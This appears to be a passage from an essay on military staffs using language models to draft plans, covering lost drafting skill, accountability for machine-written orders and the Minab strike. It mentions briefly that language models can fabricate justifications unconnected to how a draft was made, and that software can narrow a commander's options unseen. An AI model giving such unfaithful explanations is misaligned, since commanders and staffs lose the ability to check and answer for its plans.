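There seems to be no direct evidence from military planners. Nobody appears to have tested a staff that had relied on a model for a year, either by scoring the plans the staff wrote without it or by planting faults in the model's drafts and counting how many the staff found. Both tests would be fairly easy to run in an exercise.

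### What is the practice worth?

Drafting for practice is worthwhile when the chance that a staff will have to plan or check unaided, multiplied by the harm that lost skill would then do, exceeds the harm from weaker plans and lost time. Lost drafting skill does harm only when the model is unavailable, but poor checking does harm whenever the model produces a faulty draft.

Let *u* be the share of plans that a staff has to write without the model, and *h* the amount by which lost skill lowers the chance that such a plan is viable. Let *f* be the share of model drafts that are faulty, and *k* the fall in the share of those faults that the staff finds and repairs. If the staff drafts first on a share *s* of the plans for which it has the model, and each time this lowers the chance of a viable plan by *m*, the practice pays when

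$$u\,h + (1-u)\,f\,k > (1-u)\,s\,m$$

As an illustration, suppose the network is down for one plan in ten. Without the model, a practised staff writes viable plans 60% of the time and an unpractised staff 45% (*h* = 0.15). The practised staff repairs half of the model's faulty drafts and the unpractised staff 40% (*k* = 0.10). Drafting first loses three viable plans per hundred, two because officers cling to their own worse ideas and one because they have less time for the wargame (*m* = 0.03). The table gives the gains and losses in viable plans per hundred.

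| | Gain from practice | Cost of drafting first every time | Cost of drafting first one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model viable 70% of the time, checking depends on drafting | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Model viable 70% of the time, checking doesn't depend on it | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Model viable 97% of the time, checking depends on drafting | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

With the weaker model, whether staffs should always draft first depends on whether drafting keeps officers good at checking plans. If it doesn't, always drafting first is worthwhile only when the network is down for more than one plan in six. The stronger model's plans have too few faults for better checking to make much difference. For that model, the table probably makes drafting first look better than it is, because clinging to one's own ideas does more harm the further the model's plans surpass the staff's.

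A staff that drafts first on one plan in five passes easily in all three cases, but only if that much practice preserves the whole skill. Nobody has measured how much practice a staff needs. The light users in the puzzle experiment did about as well as people who had no help, which is mildly encouraging.

The harm from an outage could also be greater than estimated here. An enemy who can jam a network will probably do it just before attacking, so the plans a staff writes without the model may matter more than most. If each of those plans counts double, the gain in the middle row rises from 1.5 to 3.0, just enough to justify drafting first every time.

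Cutting staff would add to the harm. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs with more expertise per officer, but warn that they may lack the depth to cope with severed network links or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. A headquarters that halved its plans section because the model did the drafting could fail at planning without the model, even if the remaining officers had kept their skills. Having those officers draft first wouldn't make up for the missing staff.

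### Why not practise in exercises?

No one dies because of a worse plan in an exercise. If officers can keep their skills through exercises, they don't need to risk weaker plans in operations for practice. In the inequality, *s* can then be zero, and practice takes only training time.

This reply is largely right, provided the exercises make officers work without the model. An exercise where the software writes every order trains people to use the software. Some exercises should start without it, and others should cut the network halfway through without warning, much as Liu and colleagues removed their assistant.

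Exercises can also train officers directly in checking drafts, which may take less time than having them write whole plans. The organisers could put known faults into a model's draft, such as a missing bridge guard or an impossible march time, and afterwards tell the officers which ones they missed. Operations rarely provide such clear feedback. Some drafts should contain no planted faults, so that officers don't learn to reject everything. Officers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so their scores would overstate how many faults they normally catch.

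Exercises can't teach a staff about the operation it is actually in. Suppose the network fails on the third day of an attack and the main road floods. The officers have to change the plan by hand, so they need to know why the route went west of the lake and which alternatives were rejected. Officers who drafted the plan will know this, but those who only approved a model's plan may not, even if they did well in training.

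This is the best remaining skill-based argument for drafting first in operations, but it doesn't require a full rival draft. Officers can learn much of a plan's reasoning by questioning the model and wargaming its draft. They could also write the fallback plan for a network outage without the model. That would give them practice at the task they would face in an outage, and their draft wouldn't compete with the model's main plan.

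A long war weakens the case for leaving practice to exercises. A brigade that has been at the front for six months may have had no time for exercises, and some of its officers who trained before the war will have been replaced. Frequent network outages will give the staff plenty of practice, though at a bad time. If outages are rare, the brigade could have its newer officers draft routine moves and resupply runs before they see the model's plan, since a worse plan there usually just delays a convoy. It has much less reason to use its main attack for practice.

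## Who answers for a plan that the staff did not write?

Suppose a brigade attacks using a plan that a model drafted and the staff edited, and it loses a battalion at a river crossing. Investigators will ask why the battalion was there. The commander who approved the plan must still answer for it. But the commander relied on the staff's advice, and officers who only edited the plan may not know why it was designed that way.

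### What the rules already require

Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025), commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". They can assign parts of that responsibility to subordinate commanders and staff members, and hold them to it, but they keep overall responsibility. A commander who leaves the drafting to a planning officer or a model therefore still answers for the whole plan. The commander also answers for rejecting a good plan, because the policy covers what a command fails to do.

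Staff officers answer for their own areas. *Staff Positions* (2014), an older guide, makes the principal staff officers answerable to the chief of staff and together accountable for the commander's entire field of responsibilities, except any area the commander decides to control personally. A logistics officer who passes on a model's fuel plan is therefore accountable for the fuel.

The staff also owe the commander honest advice. Under the U.S. Army training circular *TC 1-05*, staff officers must not bias the evaluation criteria towards any course of action, and must work just as hard when they expect the commander to disagree. A staff that spends all night improving the model's draft, then compares it with two alternatives it wrote in twenty minutes, has biased the comparison, even if unintentionally. Officers who are fond of their own draft can also bias the comparison against the model's.

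Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" (Queguiner) to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) said that this duty usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. It falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take precautions. Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only commanders above a particular level, but the speaker saw no reason to read the treaty that way.

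The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Law of War Manual contains a similar duty. The Department of Defense updated the manual in July 2023, and the passage Lawfare quotes covers both planning and conducting attacks. According to an article in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the manual lets people attack despite some doubt about a target. But they must decide in good faith, using the information available at the time, and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

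None of these duties depends on who wrote the first draft. An officer who turns a model's draft into an order is surely one of "those who plan", because otherwise the attack would have no planner.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 probably adds little to the rules on who answers for a model's plan. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the National Defense University, read it as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI systems in operations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. This second reading better fits the directive's title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. If it is right, a model that drafts plans falls under the ordinary rules of command, staff work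 and war.

### What an editor may not know

A planner who chose the northern pass because the southern road was flooded may reconsider if the road dries out, but an officer who received the plan ready-made has no reason to do so.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software can remove options before a commander knows there was a choice. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows one "best" target, and the commander can only approve or reject it. Training commanders to be sceptical doesn't help much, because they can't weigh a target they have never seen. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if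 that takes longer.

The argument is mainly about targeting, where a system may pick one building out of thousands of images. A brigade usually has only a handful of distinct ways to attack a town, and its officers could list most of them from a map in ten minutes. If someone makes that list, the trap is easier to escape in planning than in targeting.

Staffs filter options too. A commander may see only three courses of action because a major dropped a fourth on the first evening, but the commander can ask the major why. A staff can also ask a model why its plan avoids the southern road, but CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so the reason the model gives may have played no part in the draft.

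In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) worries more about choices that nobody has made. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where planners used Claude Sonnet and other models for a real campaign plan. The models readily produced orderly plans with evenly weighted objectives and long lists of tasks. Denzel objects that a campaign needs somebody to decide which objective comes first and which may suffer for it. Planners cannot get that decision from data, however much they have, and a balanced plan makes it easy to miss that nobody has made it.

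Suppose a headquarters has to protect a port, an airfield and an ally's capital, and has enough air defence for two of them. A model drafts a plan that treats all three as essential and moves the batteries as the threat changes. Everyone can agree to that. If missiles then destroy the airfield while the batteries are elsewhere, it will be hard to find anyone who decided to leave it uncovered. Denzel thinks balanced plans appeal partly because they give everybody plausible deniability, whereas naming a main effort ties the result to a person's decision.

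The experience in Japan supports part of this argument. The models produced several defensible accounts of what the command was for, but each distorted one of its roles in favour of another. After seeing where each account failed, the planners advised the commander to stop looking for a single one and accept three roles with separate missions. This comes from one planner's report on an unusual headquarters, where military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy overlap. A brigade's course of action, by contrast, has to name a main effort, so a model that drafts the plan also chooses the main effort, and the staff may adopt that choice without noticing that the model made it. The 101st Airborne brigade at Fort Polk guarded against this by barring its AI from writing the commander's intent.

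Denzel acknowledges that committees were writing balanced plans long before language models. Denzel recommends that staffs have the model draft several competing plans, find where each one would fail, and bring those weak points to the commander. The model would do more drafting, and the staff would look for flaws in its drafts instead of writing the first one.

### When everyone is a little responsible

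Annett and Giordano describe how authority spreads out as software does more. At first the software only analyses data and makes recommendations, and the person's judgement is visible. Later it ranks and filters what people see, so they become supervisors. With more autonomy, people make the important decisions earlier, during design and authorisation, and authority is "diffused across designers, commanders, and operators". A model that drafts plans belongs somewhere in the first two stages, since a person must still approve the order and units must carry it out.

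They also point out that the same data systems may shape a decision and then report on its effects. If one model drafts the attack plan and also summarises how the attack went, the commander may be answering for results that nobody has checked independently.

Adding people to check a plan can make the checking worse, because each may look less carefully when they share responsibility. As an invented example, suppose an officer who knows that the job is theirs alone finds a hidden fault half the time, while five officers who each assume that the other four are looking each find it one time in ten. Together, the five would find it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), less often than the one officer.

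None of these writers measured whether officers feel less responsible for a plan that a model wrote. The player who deferred to the machine in the Army War College game is one anecdote. A staff college could test the idea by giving two groups the same draft with the same planted faults, telling one group that a fellow officer wrote it and the other that a model did. If the second group found fewer faults, feeling less responsible would be one possible explanation, and the organisers could ask its members whether they felt that way. A mock board of inquiry could then assign blame for the same failed plan, presented once as an officer's work and once as a model's, to test whether officers are also *held* less responsible.

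Assigning blame for a strike can take a long time, as a case from the war with Iran shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to a United Nations mission. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security reports that the school shared its block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

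EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Military records still listed the school as a Guard facility, and the Maven software put it on its list of recommended targets. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle how much blame belongs to whoever kept the records, whoever reviewed the list and whoever cut the specialists' jobs.

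Months after the strike, leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By late October the Pentagon had published no findings. A legal analysis by Orenstein, quoted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Minab Revisited* (2026), suggests that the realistic charge would be neglect of duty under Article 92 of American military law. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. On that reasoning, an officer whose job was to check a list could be at fault for approving it without a proper check, whether a person or a machine compiled it.

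Minab was a targeting failure, and the account of Maven's part in it is second-hand. The case is also weak evidence for independent drafting, because officers compiling the target list by hand would have started from the same outdated records. They might still have caught the error, since the work Maven did in minutes had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and someone might have used that time to check a recent photograph.

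### Commanders seldom write their own plans

Commanders answered for plans they did not write long before language models. A brigade commander usually approves a plan that several majors and captains wrote. A commander who takes over in mid-campaign answers for orders whose writers may have left. These commanders are still held accountable because they can find out what the plan involves and can say no to it.

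*The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* explains that a reasonable targeting decision depends on the quality of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment, on what remains uncertain, and on other possible explanations. Commanders can demand the same for any plan. If a model's draft sends tanks over a bridge, somebody should be able to name the report that gives the bridge's load limit and say how old the report is. This takes a good search through the files, which would be just as necessary if a captain had written the draft.

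A commander who gets only one finished plan, an hour before the order is due, can refuse it only in theory, because there is nothing to replace it with. This happens with human staffs too. A second course of action solves the problem, and a model could write it, as long as it differed from the first in some way that mattered and officers had checked it.

Speed makes it harder for a commander to understand a plan or refuse it. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the targeting systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A commander who approves that many strikes in a day can't know much about each of them. A brigade issues far fewer orders, so its commander has a better chance of understanding them, unless the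 headquarters uses the time it saves on drafting to issue more.

### Refusing a better plan

A commander who rejects the model's draft, uses a worse plan and loses soldiers has to answer for that as well. Such a decision is hard to judge afterwards. Take the earlier example, in which the model's draft works 70% of the time and the staff's 60%, and suppose that they fail independently. When the staff's plan fails, the model's would have worked 70% of the time, and when the model's fails, the staff's would have worked 60% of the time. So an inquiry that replays the rejected plan after a failure will usually find that it would have succeeded, whichever plan the commander chose.

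A fairer inquiry would ask whether the choice made sense given what the commander knew then, which is also the manual's standard for targeting. It is easy to defend overruling the model because engineers condemned a bridge in its plan that morning, but harder to defend doing so out of a general dislike of machine-written plans if the model has a good record on similar problems. Across a hundred operations like the one above, a commander who always chose the staff's plan over the model's would lose about ten more. No single inquiry would examine those ten losses together. If inquiries blamed only commanders who had trusted the software, commanders would soon learn to refuse good drafts.

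The law may also come to require more use of software. Another article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series observes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new methods of gathering and combining information. If a model could compare a target list with recent imagery in a few minutes, a commander who refused to use it would struggle to claim that the headquarters had done everything feasible. But this is an argument for using models to check plans, which a staff can do without accepting the model's own plan.

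### How to tell whether a staff owns a plan

The simplest way to test whether officers understand a plan is to question them without the text or the model. The commander asks what the plan assumes, which alternatives they rejected and why. Then the commander changes a fact, for example by saying that a bridge is down. Officers who have only memorised a list of assumptions probably can't suggest what to do next, because they don't know why the plan uses that bridge.

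A staff can learn a plan's assumptions without having written it, and the prompts that Ghosh and colleagues tested would be a good start. Learning which alternatives were rejected, and why, is harder. The officers may just repeat two from the model's draft, and if the draft left out an attack from the south, nobody may think of it. If each officer wrote a few lines before reading the draft, the staff would have some alternatives of its own without writing a full independent draft.

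Naming one officer to validate each product would address the problem of five people each assuming that someone else is checking it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly propose that, in targeting, a specific person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the targets or recommended lethal force. In planning, one person can rarely judge the fuel, the artillery and the law, so each part of the order needs its own named person, and someone has to check that the parts fit together.

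The named officer could become a scapegoat, such as a tired captain who signs forty pages at three in the morning. The view of the law at the IIHL round table was that precautions are the duty of people with the authority and practical ability to take them. This suggests that a headquarters should name only officers who have time to check the plan and the power to stop it. CSET also recommends that people pass an examination before they operate such systems in lethal operations. The validator doesn't need to have written a rival draft, and might be better off without one to defend.

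A record of what the staff changed, and why, would help an inquiry reconstruct the decision. But a record with no changes could mean either that the draft was good or that nobody read it, so the record should also list what officers checked and left alone. If they have to justify only their changes, accepting the draft takes less work than changing it. Talbert makes this point about software in which questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, and suggests that anyone authorising a strike should first give a one-sentence reason. A staff could also give a one-sentence reason for each of a plan's main decisions, whether it kept the model's version or replaced it.

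Such records would be useful even when nothing went wrong. Over a year of exercises, they would show how often officers' changes improved a draft and how often they made it worse, which nobody now knows. Staffs can keep them without writing their own plan, but if a staff has written one, it should go in the file so that somebody can test both plans later.

There won't always be time for all of these checks. If the order has to go out in twenty minutes, the officers may have checked the fuel and the bridge loads but be unable to defend the rest of the model's plan. Their duty of honest advice then requires them to tell the commander exactly that. The commander may still be right to approve the plan, particularly if the alternative is one that the same exhausted officers would have to write in that time.
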